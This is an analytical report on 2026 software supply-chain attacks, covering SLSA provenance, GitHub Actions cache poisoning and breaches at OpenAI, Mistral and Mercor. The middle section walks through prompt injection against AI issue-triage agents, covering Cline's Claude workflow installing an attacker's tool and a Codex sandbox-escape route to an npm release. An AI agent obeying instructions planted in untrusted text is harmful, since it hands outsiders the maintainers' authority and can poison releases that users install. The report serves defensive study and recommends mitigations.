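At its third level, SLSA requires that a build be unable to "inject false entries into a build cache used by another build". This is the rule that the TanStack attack broke most plainly. The platform has to guarantee this protection however a project writes its workflows, and GitHub did not do so in May 2026. SLSA counts two more violations: the build could reach the identity that signed its provenance, and one run could influence the environment of a later one. The second of these is largely the same cache problem.

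The label was therefore wrong. The SLSA project rates npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but GitHub's documentation also gives Level 2 for attestations used on their own, even though GitHub would have more to gain from a higher rating.

Part of the confusion may come from the attestation's format. The file is labelled SLSA provenance, version 1, but it contains no level. Under the specification, the person or program checking a package keeps a list of trusted build platforms and the level to which each is trusted, and treats any unlisted platform as Level 1. A signature can be valid at any of these levels, so the phrase "valid Level 3 attestation" combines the signature's validity with the checker's judgement of the platform.

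GitHub recommends reaching Level 3 by building in a reusable workflow, which many repositories share and individual projects do not edit. According to SLSA, this moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow. A reusable workflow would not have been enough to protect TanStack if it had restored the same cache. npm's example release workflow now turns caching off, with a comment saying never to use it in release builds.

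SLSA argues that a platform that really met Level 3 would have prevented the cache poisoning, which seems right for the route this attacker took. But SLSA acknowledges that the standard does not cover the mistake that let the attacker's code run. That code could have stolen any other secret the workflow held.

### openapi-react-query-codegen, August 2026

Three months later, an attacker published malicious packages with valid provenance without using a cache. The attacker targeted openapi-react-query-codegen, which generates code for use with another TanStack library and has about 150,000 downloads a week, according to Mend's *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen*.

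Its release workflow started when someone wrote "npm publish" in a comment on a pull request. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* explains that the workflow did not check who had written the comment. On 28 August the attacker opened a pull request from a fork and posted that comment. The workflow fetched the fork's code and installed its dependencies, and the installation ran a script the attacker had added. The job had permission to request OIDC tokens for publishing, so the script could do what the malware at TanStack had done.

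Ten malicious versions appeared between 20:00 and 20:21 UTC. During that time, anyone who requested the latest version from npm got a malicious one. *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen* (Kennedy, 2026) confirms that the malware shipped with valid provenance. OSV listed the package in its public record of malicious packages at 22:59 (*MAL-2026-15494*, 2026), more than two and a half hours after the last upload.

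The attacker's identity is uncertain. The malware belonged to the same family as the malware used against TanStack, but *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen* (Benamou, 2026) reports that police in Australia had arrested the people behind TeamPCP about a day earlier, so someone else may have been using the group's tools.

By then, GitHub had restricted cache writes for untrusted triggers and made its standard action refuse to fetch a fork's code under the most commonly exploited triggers. The cache restriction was irrelevant here, and the limit on fetching code did not prevent the attack. Isolating builds from one another, as SLSA's third level requires, would not have been enough either, because the attacker's code was in the release build from the start. Checking the commenter's role in the project would have stopped this attacker, who had no stolen account.

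### Did provenance give false assurance?

Carta calls attestations a "trust amplifier" when the pipeline behind them is compromised, because users who see a verified source become less suspicious of packages that an attacker has published from inside the project. Installing only TanStack packages with valid provenance would have given users no protection on the evening of 11 May.

Checking for attestations can still expose a release that an attacker uploads directly with a stolen token, like the last two malicious versions of Ultralytics. A missing attestation can therefore be good evidence of an attack, even though a valid one is weak evidence of safety. According to SLSA's specification, provenance does nothing unless somebody inspects it.

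The case for trusted publishing is stronger. In a 2026 review of its defences, GitHub called removing long-lived credentials from pipelines the "number one thing" a project can do against such attacks. If TanStack had stored an npm token for its release job, the same malware could have stolen it from the runner and published the same 84 versions. The attacker could then have kept publishing with the token until someone revoked it. With trusted publishing, the attacker had to run code in another release job to publish again, and could no longer do so once TanStack had cleared the cache and repaired the workflow.

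Attestations also help investigators narrow their search. The TanStack attestations pointed to particular runs of the release workflow, which ruled out a stolen password and directed attention to whatever those runs had loaded. The team found the poisoned cache about an hour and forty minutes after the first public report. Linsley does not mention whether the attestations helped, but attestations had helped at Ultralytics in much the same situation.

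None of this addresses Linsley's complaint that trusted publishing includes no review of individual releases. Later in May, npm introduced an optional review called staged publishing. The workflow uploads a version, but users cannot install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login check. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends allowing workflows only to stage packages, so that a compromised workflow cannot publish directly. Since September, maintainers have also had to wait for npm to finish scanning a version for malware before they can approve it.

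Approval would probably have stopped the TanStack attack, because a maintainer would have had to accept two new versions of 42 packages from runs that had failed. It would be less reliable against malware hidden in an expected release with the right version number and valid provenance. Workflows connected to npm before 20 May 2026, including TanStack's, also remain exposed because they can publish directly until someone changes the setting.

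## AI agents in the pipeline as a way in

The attacks on TanStack and openapi-react-query-codegen required submitting code and getting a workflow to run it. If an AI agent handles a project's issues (the bug reports and requests that almost anyone can post on a public repository), an attacker may only need to write a sentence in an issue.

An agent is a language model that has tools, such as a shell or a file editor, and chooses which to use. Maintainers of busy projects use agents to read and label new issues, spot duplicates and ask for missing details. Agents also review pull requests before a person looks at them. Setting one up takes little work, since the AI companies publish ready-made actions. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found Anthropic's claude-code-action in 5,212 workflows and OpenAI's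 codex-action in 492.

### From a sentence to a release

A workflow for sorting issues typically goes through these steps:

1. Someone opens an issue, and GitHub starts the workflow from the default branch.
2. The workflow copies the issue's title and text into the agent's prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions.
3. The agent reads the prompt and uses its tools, which run on the project's runner.

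The model receives the maintainers' text and the stranger's text together as one input. If the issue contains instructions, the model may follow them as if they came from the maintainers. This attack is called prompt injection. It resembles the script injection at elementary-data, where a comment's text became part of a shell command. However, script injection needs valid shell syntax, which a workflow can keep out of its commands, while an injected prompt can be ordinary English.

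An attacker can get from there to a malicious release only if three conditions hold at once. The table shows how Cline, an AI coding tool discussed below, met each one.

| Condition | At Cline | If Cline had removed it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's text reaches the agent | Anyone could start the workflow by opening an issue | Only people the project trusted could have instructed the agent |
| The agent can execute code | It had a shell | It could have posted a misleading comment or label |
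| The run shares a cache with a release job, or has publishing secrets | It shared a cache with the nightly release | The attacker could have stolen the agent's API key but not altered a release |

Removing any one condition prevents an attack from reaching a release, although lesser harm may still be possible. Execution is the easiest condition to overlook, because an agent without a shell can still run code if it can edit a file that a later step executes. Even a model with no tools can cause harm if a script runs its output as a command.

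### Cline, December 2025 to February 2026

Cline is an open-source tool that runs inside editors such as VS Code and has passed five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. They let any GitHub user trigger it and gave the agent a shell, file editing and web access, but they limited its repository token to reading code and writing to issues. The only other secret the agent could access directly was an Anthropic API key.

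In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes finding the weakness within days. Khan tested it in a copy of the repository, using an issue title written to look like an error message, with an instruction for the agent to install a helper tool before continuing. The tool's address appeared to belong to Cline's own repository but led to a commit in a fork, a trick the TanStack attacker later used. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the tool in every test, and the install script, which was not part of the model's input, ran Khan's code.

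Code on that runner could not publish anything by itself, but the workflow ran on the default branch and so shared a cache with the two workflows that published Cline's nightly versions. An attacker could therefore poison the cache, as Khan did at Angular that month, and wait for the nightly run at about 2:00 UTC to restore it.

Cline's credentials for publishing nightly versions, which are automatic test builds, could also publish production releases, so anyone who stole them could attack ordinary users as well as testers. VS Code's marketplace and Open VSX, another store for editor extensions, tie a publishing token to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and one publisher owned both the nightly and the production extension. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline published both versions of its command-line tool under the same package name.

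Cline later told Khan that its production releases had required a maintainer's approval, which helped reduce the exposure. But the rule applied to Cline's release workflow, and a thief with the token could publish outside it. Khan recommended separate package names and a separate publisher account for nightly versions, so that a nightly token would be useless for anything else.

Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. Khan wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the company's security address again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the team removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It also stopped using the cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials.

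By then someone had probably stolen the npm token. It still worked because Cline had deleted the wrong token, and on 17 February at 11:26 UTC an unknown person used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. This version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added install script, which installed OpenClaw, the agent software behind hackerbot-claw. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

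LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in that time. As with LiteLLM, the number of affected machines may be lower than the number of downloads. Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that nobody received malicious code, but the intruder could have used the same install script to run anything. Cline's audit found no unauthorised releases of its editor extensions, which update automatically on many users' machines and would have been a far more damaging target.

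### What is known about the intruder

Someone tampered with Cline's cache more than a week before Khan published. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly runs failed without output in the clean-up step of GitHub's standard action for fetching code. That step very rarely fails, but Khan's cache-poisoning tool, Cacheract, replaces it, and a faulty replacement fails in this way. The runs had also restored cache entries that lacked the expected packages. The workflow that published the nightly version to npm failed in the same way, and it had access to the npm token.

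These failures are good evidence of cache poisoning, but they do not show that the theft succeeded in those particular runs. Evidence of theft came on 10 February, when an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials for npm and Open VSX. Cline replied that it had replaced all the credentials. The release a week later proved the emailer right about npm, though Cline maintains that it had replaced the Open VSX token on 9 February.

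It is only an inference that the intruder first got code onto a runner through the issue workflow. Khan calls that workflow "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Cline explains how an attacker could have used the workflow but says only that a third party used the token. Cline also removed automated workflows that reviewed pull requests, so the issue workflow may not have been the only way in.

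*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* names a bug hunter with the account "glthub-actions" (with an "l" in place of the first "i"), who found Khan's public test before Khan announced it and then attacked the issue workflow. This would explain why the tampering began in the weeks when only Khan and Cline were supposed to know about the weakness. But Aikido had already publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration, and Cacheract was available to everyone, so an attacker could also have found the weakness independently.

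The intruder must have obtained the token before Cline removed the workflow on the day of the disclosure, most likely during the failed nightly runs. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) therefore cannot be literally right that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after the disclosure. It is not known whether the same person tampered with the cache, emailed anonymously and published version 2.3.0.

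If the intruder did use the issue workflow, Cline could have prevented the attack by acting on Khan's report at any time in the 30 days before the first signs of tampering.

### The route to OpenAI's Codex package

On 11 November 2026, Worty and Madder, two researchers at Depi, published *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*. They write that Depi's scanner, which had already traced the route through TanStack's workflows, flagged a workflow in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of Depi's customers had assumed that the alert was a false positive.

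The workflow used Codex itself to suggest labels for new issues. Any GitHub user could start it, and the issue's title and text went straight into the prompt. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, sets out the route from there to the npm package @openai/codex:

1. An issue with injected instructions gets the agent to run shell commands, whose purpose the attacker has disguised.
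2. The commands escape the agent's sandbox and read the repository token and the cache credential from the runner's memory.
3. The attacker uses them to poison the cache of a build workflow with more rights, which runs the attacker's file during its tests.
4. The attacker creates a fake Codex release. When a maintainer deletes it, a workflow that the attacker has prepared starts, with access to an OIDC token.
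5. Through trusted publishing, that workflow can upload a malicious version of the package.

The sandbox should have confined the agent's commands, but it left open a channel to the runner's own processes. OpenAI's setup was more careful than Cline's in keeping the secrets outside the agent's environment. The fourth step requires a maintainer's help, but a maintainer who finds an unfamiliar release would very likely delete it.

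Worty and Madder claim that the weakness let them "gain control over the publishing pipeline" of the real package, and stress that this was not a test environment. Antipov's account is narrower. Depi showed command execution and token theft in its own test environment, and did not confirm the release of a malicious version. It also tested the sandbox escape with a setting that let the agent write to its working folder, while OpenAI's public workflow used a stricter, read-only setting. The research therefore shows a serious weakness in the workflow and a plausible route to the package, but it does not show that the whole route worked against OpenAI's actual configuration. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the npm package.

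Depi reported the finding through Bugcrowd, a platform for security reports. OpenAI fixed the workflow and paid an initial $1,000, but the final assessment was still open in mid-November. Antipov doesn't date the report or the fix. The research probably began around May 2026, because Worty and Madder call it their first project together and say they had joined forces six months earlier. Wang and colleagues, who had independently examined the same labelling workflow, already listed their own report about it as acknowledged in May. OpenAI therefore knew by then that outsiders could inject instructions, though not necessarily that the route might extend to npm.

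The cache step suggests that at least part of the research dates from before 26 June, when GitHub's read-only rule for the cache took effect. Opening an issue is not on GitHub's list of triggers that keep write access, so after that date an attacker could have got a poisoned entry into the build workflow only by first gaining control of a run with more rights. Antipov also cautions that the cache step depends on the workflow's exact permissions. It is unclear whether Depi completed this step before the change or only described it. The attack on Cline predates the change, which would now stop it at the cache step too.

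### How many workflows are open to this

In a May 2026 study, Wang and colleagues searched across GitHub for the same weakness seen at Cline and Codex. They call it agentic workflow injection, a flaw in which untrusted text from a GitHub event enters an agent's input and then influences what the agent or later steps do with the workflow's authority. They distinguish two patterns. In "prompt-to-agent", the injected text influences an agent that has tools, as happened at Cline. In "prompt-to-script", it influences the model's answer, and a later script acts on that answer.

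In OpenAI's labelling workflow, an outsider could try to make Codex run commands, or could influence the list of labels that Codex returned and that a script then applied to the issue.

To find such workflows, the researchers built a program called TaintAWI. It uses taint analysis, a standard method for following untrusted data through a program without running it:

1. It marks everything an outsider can write as tainted, including issue titles, comments and branch names.
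2. It builds a graph of how data moves through the workflow, including between jobs, and passes the mark along every connection.
3. If tainted text reaches a model's prompt, it treats the model's answer as tainted too, because no analysis of the workflow file can tell how the text will affect the answer.
4. It looks for places where tainted data reaches an agent with tools, or a script that can change something.
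5. It discards cases where an effective check keeps outsiders out, such as a list of permitted users. An instruction in the prompt to ignore injection attempts does not count as a check.

The researchers ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, all of which used an AI action. In 881 of them, an outsider's text could reach a dangerous point. An effective check protected 362 of these, and TaintAWI reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed the reports by hand and confirmed 496 as exploitable. The other 23 (4.4%) were false alarms. Of the confirmed cases, 343 were previously unknown and 153 were public but still unfixed.

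The number of weaknesses TaintAWI missed is less certain. Four other tools raised roughly 5,800 alerts that TaintAWI did not. The researchers checked 400 of these and found 13 real weaknesses. At that rate, TaintAWI would have missed around 200 vulnerable workflows, or fewer if several tools flagged the same ones. The estimate excludes weaknesses that none of the tools flagged.

The 496 cases counted as exploitable also differ widely in how much harm an attacker could do. In 393 of them, the workflow used GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends text to a model and returns the answer but has no tools of its own. An attacker may only be able to cause a wrong label or a strange comment there, although some of the scripts that use the answer can do more. The other 103 cases involve agents with tools and are closer to Cline's. The study excludes cache poisoning and sandbox escapes, so it does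 not show how many of the 103 could lead to a malicious release.

The study's figures for the most common actions allow a comparison that bears on how to prevent these attacks:

| Action | Can restrict who starts it | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-inference (GitHub) | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| run-gemini-cli (Google) | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| claude-code-base-action (Anthropic) | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
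| codex-action (OpenAI) | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| claude-code-action (Anthropic) | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The actions with a built-in restriction have by far the lowest shares, even though Cline and OpenAI had both set theirs to allow everyone. The gap may be partly due to people using the actions for different tasks, and partly to copying of workflows. Of the 26 workflows whose maintainers responded to the researchers, seven are named "summary.yml", which suggests a common template. Google's official example for run-gemini-cli was vulnerable until Wang and colleagues reported it.

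A restriction built into the action protected 38% of the 881 workflows, but only 6.4% had a check written by the workflow's author. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI actions the researchers examined let maintainers restrict who can start them.

The researchers prioritized 187 of the new cases for reporting, all in repositories that people appeared to use, but 102 of these had no private channel for security reports. They formally reported the other 85. By the time they wrote the paper, 26 maintainers had responded and accepted or fixed 24 cases.

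### Better models or fewer tools

If models reliably refused injected instructions, projects could leave their workflows as they are. The AI code reviewer that refused hackerbot-claw's planted instructions is some evidence that this is possible. Reliable refusal would be especially helpful where an agent needs its tools, for example to reproduce a bug or test a fix, because restricting those tools makes the agent less useful.

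Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, followed Khan's instructions in every test. Depi got Codex to run disguised commands. In July, eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covered a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team. In it, a repository that looked clean exposed Claude Code to prompt injection and could have given an outsider remote control of the machine. These individual demonstrations used different models and tasks, and they do not show how often a current model would refuse.

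Even a much better model would have difficulty refusing reliably. Khan's test required the model to install a package, which coding agents do all the time, and the harmful part was in a script the model never saw. The model would have to treat an ordinary request as suspicious because of who had made it, but the prompt mixed the outsider's words with the maintainers'.

An attacker can also keep trying. If a model refuses 99% of injected instructions and each attempt is independent, an attacker who opens 100 issues has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred strange issues in one repository would attract attention, but an attacker could spread them over many repositories, as the prt-scan campaign did with pull requests.

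Some workflows also benefit from model improvements later than others. Cline's was set to use a specific version of Claude, so a better model would have made no difference until someone edited the file.

Restricting an agent's tools is a defence that does not depend on the model's judgement. Cline concluded that giving a model a shell in a pipeline that handles untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It removed its AI workflows and says that any future ones will be read-only, without a shell. OpenAI kept its automatic issue labelling, which had never needed a shell, but replaced the agent with a plain request to a model that cannot run commands. An outsider may still be able to get an issue mislabelled, but cannot use the model to run commands on the runner.

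Advice about the input is harder to apply. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* tells users to limit who can start the workflow, which GitHub or the action can enforce. It also tells them to sanitise text from issues and pull requests. Sanitising can remove hidden comments, but no filter can recognise every sentence that a model might take as an instruction. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the outsider's words out of the maintainers' instructions, but the model still reads them, so the restriction on its commands probably provides most of the protection.

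## What the attacks reached inside AI companies

Malicious packages reached OpenAI twice in the spring of 2026. The first ran in a workflow that signed the company's Mac applications, and the second infected two employees' computers. There is no sign that anyone attacked OpenAI through its issue-labelling workflow.

### Axios and OpenAI's signing workflow

JavaScript programs use Axios to send requests over the web. According to *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026), Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. A RAT, or remote access trojan, is a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer.

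The attackers started with the lead maintainer, and *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's account. About two weeks before the malicious release, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited the maintainer to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what were probably fake staff profiles. During a later video call, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date. They installed the supposed update, which was a trojan that gave the attackers the credentials for the npm account.

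On 31 March at 00:21 UTC, the attackers published Axios 1.14.1. Its own code was unchanged from 1.14.0, but it listed a new dependency whose install script downloaded a second trojan. Users began reporting the problem on GitHub at about 01:00, and the attackers deleted the reports. Another maintainer noticed but could not lock out the hijacked account because it had more rights than theirs. They contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

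Axios already used trusted publishing for its current releases, but this did not stop the attackers because the maintainer's account could still publish directly. Paganini (2026) reports in *Google links Axios npm supply chain attack to North Korea-linked APT UNC1069* that Google attributes the attack to a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. Tafani-Dereeper considers the attack unrelated to TeamPCP's attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM earlier that month.

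OpenAI's signing workflow ran version 1.14.1 during those three hours. The workflow had access to certificate and notarization material for ChatGPT Desktop, the Codex app, Codex CLI and the Atlas browser.

OpenAI says the causes were that the workflow referred to an action by a tag instead of a commit hash and that it set no minimum age for new packages. The missing minimum age was probably the more important cause, because even an action pinned to a commit hash can install the newest version of a package when it runs. A minimum age of one day would have blocked both the malicious version of Axios and the dependency added to it, which the attackers had first published about 18 hours earlier.

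OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not steal the certificate, based on when the malware ran, when the workflow loaded the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. It did not publish the times, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning, but the malware's design makes the conclusion more plausible. Tafani-Dereeper found that the trojan first sent the attackers lists of files from a few folders and then checked for commands once a minute. To take a certificate, the attackers or their server would have had to send the right command before the job ended.

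The trojan's Linux version also crashed on typical build machines, but this probably did not protect OpenAI. OpenAI does not say which operating system its runner used, but Apple's signing tools run on Macs, and Tafani-Dereeper describes no such fault in the Mac version.

The company replaced the certificate anyway. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or other systems, or that anyone had altered its software.

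### Why OpenAI delayed revocation

A developer signs an application with a private key, and a certificate from Apple ties that key to the developer. Changing the application afterwards breaks the signature. Notarization is a separate check in which Apple scans a submitted copy of the application for known malware and issues a ticket if it finds none. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, applications from outside the App Store need both under the default settings of macOS 10.15.

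A thief with OpenAI's key could therefore sign malware as OpenAI but would still need a notarization ticket from Apple. Anyone in the distribution chain can submit an app for notarization, so changing OpenAI's notarization login would not have stopped the thief. Apple had to refuse to notarize new apps signed with the old certificate, and OpenAI arranged this before revoking the certificate. After that, a Mac would block a newly signed fake unless the user deliberately bypassed the protection.

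In the days between the attack and the block, a thief could have obtained a notarization ticket for malware that Apple's scan did not recognise. OpenAI reviewed every notarization under the old certificate and found no unexpected ones.

Revoking a certificate also blocks genuine applications signed with it. According to Apple's *Developer ID*, a Mac will not install an application signed with a revoked certificate, or open one that is already installed. Immediate revocation could have disabled ChatGPT and Codex for people who had not yet updated. OpenAI scheduled the revocation for 8 May, four weeks after its notice, and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it found signs of misuse.

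As far as anyone has shown, the precaution caused OpenAI's users more trouble than the attack did. Some users evidently missed the notice, and in May AppleInsider reported that Macs were identifying old copies of ChatGPT as malware and moving them to the Trash. heise online's *Alleged malware* advised readers to download the application again from OpenAI's website. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user wondered whether the two companies were feuding, and an Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's statement. Businesses that allow only applications with a known certificate fingerprint had to update their rules, according to an OpenAI help page.

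### Two infected computers at OpenAI

The attack on TanStack came three days after the revocation, and its malware reached the computers of two OpenAI employees. It then got into some of the internal source-code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers took "limited credential material" from these repositories and said they took no code or other information.

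The repositories also contained signing certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows, and one passage of OpenAI's notice adds Android. OpenAI does not say whether the certificates were among the stolen credentials, but it treated them as exposed and re-signed all its applications with new certificates.

The exposed Mac certificate was probably the replacement that OpenAI had introduced after Axios, and so only about a month old.

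OpenAI again had new notarizations blocked immediately and gave Mac users until 12 June, thirty days after the notice, to update. The block protected Mac users in the meantime, but OpenAI describes no similar measure for Windows. If the attackers obtained the keys, the Windows key may have been more useful to them than the Mac key.

OpenAI isolated the affected computers, ended the employees' login sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy its code. It found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no sign that the attackers had returned.

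After the Axios attack, OpenAI had sped up the rollout of several controls, including a minimum release age and software to check the provenance of new packages. The rollout was in stages, and the two computers did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI says these settings would have prevented the download. The claim is convincing for the minimum release age, because npm removed the malicious TanStack versions within hours of their release. A provenance check alone would probably have accepted them, because their attestations were valid.

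Both incidents also exposed signing certificates. In March the malware ran in the signing workflow. In May it ran on employees' computers and reached certificates through the employees' access to repositories, so securing the workflow alone would not have prevented the second exposure.

### The Mistral packages

The worm in the TanStack packages also reached Mistral. Mistral (2026) lists nine malicious versions of three npm packages, as well as version 2.4.6 of its Python package. GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026) reports that the first npm versions appeared on 11 May at 22:45 UTC, a little over three hours after the last malicious TanStack upload. The malicious npm and Python versions were each available for roughly three hours.

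The malicious code in the npm versions failed because it called a file that was not in the package. The code in the Python version worked, but only on Linux, where it collected credentials from common locations in the background. Mistral warned that copies could remain in build caches, container images and companies' own package mirrors after the registries removed the originals.

Mistral traced the releases to an infected developer's computer and reported no impact on its infrastructure. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) adds that Mistral's repository had no commit, tag or release run for version 2.4.6. The upload had bypassed the usual pipeline, which used trusted publishing. The worm had presumably found a credential on the computer that could still publish directly, the same gap the Axios attackers had used.

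A few days later, an account using TeamPCP's name offered about 450 of Mistral's internal repositories for $25,000. The seller described 5 GB of code for training, testing and running models, and threatened to publish it if nobody bought it within a week. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no samples or technical proof in the offer. The offer listed plausible repository names, but these are easy to invent.

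TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* presents the theft of 450 repositories as fact, although the number comes from the seller. It also quotes a statement in which Mistral confirmed more than it had in its notice. Mistral said the attackers had compromised a system for managing its code, but that the affected data was not part of its core repositories. It denied that they had reached its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments.

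The attackers therefore probably got some of Mistral's internal data, but nobody has confirmed how much or how valuable it was. Mistral's notice does not mention this system and is hard to reconcile with the later statement, unless the company considers the system separate from its infrastructure.

### Mercor and its customers' secrets

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In its first statement, in early April 2026, it confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the March attack on LiteLLM (Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*).

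Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), posted on a Massachusetts government website, confirms that the attacker downloaded data. The attacker had access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March. The malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI for less than three hours, so the attacker probably used credentials or access gained in that time to stay in Mercor's systems for days.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. Mercor (2026) says that sensitive information was affected for "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that the impact on customer information was also very limited. It found no evidence of fraud using the experts' data and says no employee data was affected.

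The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the group published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make the theft more credible but do not show how much data was taken.

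The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. These figures come from the hackers and court filings. According to a lawsuit, more than 40,000 people were exposed. This does not necessarily contradict Mercor, because 40,000 people would be less than 1% of its five million experts.

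AI companies were mainly worried about exposing their training methods. Mercor's files could show how a customer chose its data and instructed people to label it, which a competitor might find more useful than the data itself. The Next Web, citing Wired, reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated without pausing its projects. In June, Mercor said that all the leading AI companies had since increased their work with it. That suggests they accepted the remaining risk, but the attacker may still have learned about their methods. No public evidence shows a competitor using such information.

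One report describes outsiders using information from the Mercor breach to reach an AI company's model. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies, according to Fortune (2026). One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined this person's login with details from the breach to find the model.

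A source showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use the model but are not enough by themselves to establish that the Mercor data had helped. The source said the group used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor, and said there was no indication that anything beyond the vendor was involved or that its own systems were affected.

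### What outsiders can confirm

There is no public evidence that these attacks led to altered models or stolen weights at OpenAI, Mistral or Anthropic. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model independently of the company. The malware that reached OpenAI and Mistral mainly searched for credentials, and developers' computers are unlikely to hold the weights of the largest models. But a stolen credential can give access to a server that does hold them, so what the attackers did with the credentials matters most.

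An attacker might be able to alter a model by changing only its training data or the code that trains it. Mercor reports that the attacker downloaded data, but it has not said publicly whether the attacker could also have changed any. OpenAI says it checked its published software for unauthorised changes, but does not mention a similar check of its models.

Outsiders can verify some of the companies' statements much more easily than others:

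| Statement | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Mistral's malicious npm code could not run | Anyone with a copy of the packages |
| No unexpected Mac software was notarized under OpenAI's certificates | Apple, which stores the tickets |
| Only limited credentials left OpenAI's repositories | OpenAI and the forensics firm it hired |
| The Mercor breach affected few experts | Mercor and its investigators, and partly anyone with the stolen data |
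| The access to Mythos did not extend beyond the vendor | Anthropic and the vendor |

The value of a company's statement that it found no evidence of theft depends on what its systems recorded and how long its investigators looked. OpenAI published its findings on the TanStack attack two days after it happened. Mistral closed its investigation a day later, while Mercor did not announce that its investigation had ended until 25 June. Early statements can miss something even when they are honest. OpenAI and Mercor both hired outside investigators, which adds some credibility, but their statements give conclusions without the underlying records.

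Companies can also be wrong about their repairs. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* (2026) reports that nearly five months after credentials were stolen in the March attack on LiteLLM, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some and found that a number still worked, although the organisation they belonged to insisted it had replaced them. The article does not name the organisation, so the finding can't be tied to OpenAI, Mistral or Mercor, but it is a reason to want evidence beyond a company's own statement.

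The public also hears mostly about incidents that a company cannot easily keep secret. OpenAI had to tell Mac users why their applications would stop working, Mistral's malicious packages were public, and Mercor had to notify people whose personal information the attacker had taken. The theft of source code or training methods might have no visible effect, particularly if the thief did not try to sell them. The lack of reports of such thefts at other AI companies is therefore only weak evidence that none took place.

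## Separating untrusted code from release builds

The TanStack attack, which spread to OpenAI and Mistral, needed three things to go wrong in turn. A trusted workflow ran a stranger's code, the code saved altered files in the main branch's cache, and a job with publishing rights restored them. Preventing any one of these would have protected the release. GitHub made the first two harder by default in 2026 but left each project to prevent the third.

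### Keeping outsiders' code out of trusted runs

A project can rule out pwn requests by testing outsiders' code only under the ordinary pull_request trigger, where the code has no access to secrets and cannot write to main's cache. The drawback is that these tests cannot use a private registry or a cloud account, or post results on the pull request.

Some organisations accept this trade-off everywhere. Astral, which makes development tools for Python, forbids many of GitHub's most dangerous triggers and says GitHub Actions has "poor security defaults". Fiedler and Larson removed dangerous triggers from the Python Software Foundation's three GitHub organisations, including the one that runs PyPI.

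Many projects have not separated untrusted code from release builds. *github actions security in python packages* (2026) counted 7,025 repositories of PyPI projects with a dangerous trigger, and 21,166 that might let outside text become part of a command. The counts use the rules of zizmor, an open-source scanner for workflow files. They are upper bounds because a workflow file does not show whether the repository's settings make the token read-only or require a person's approval.

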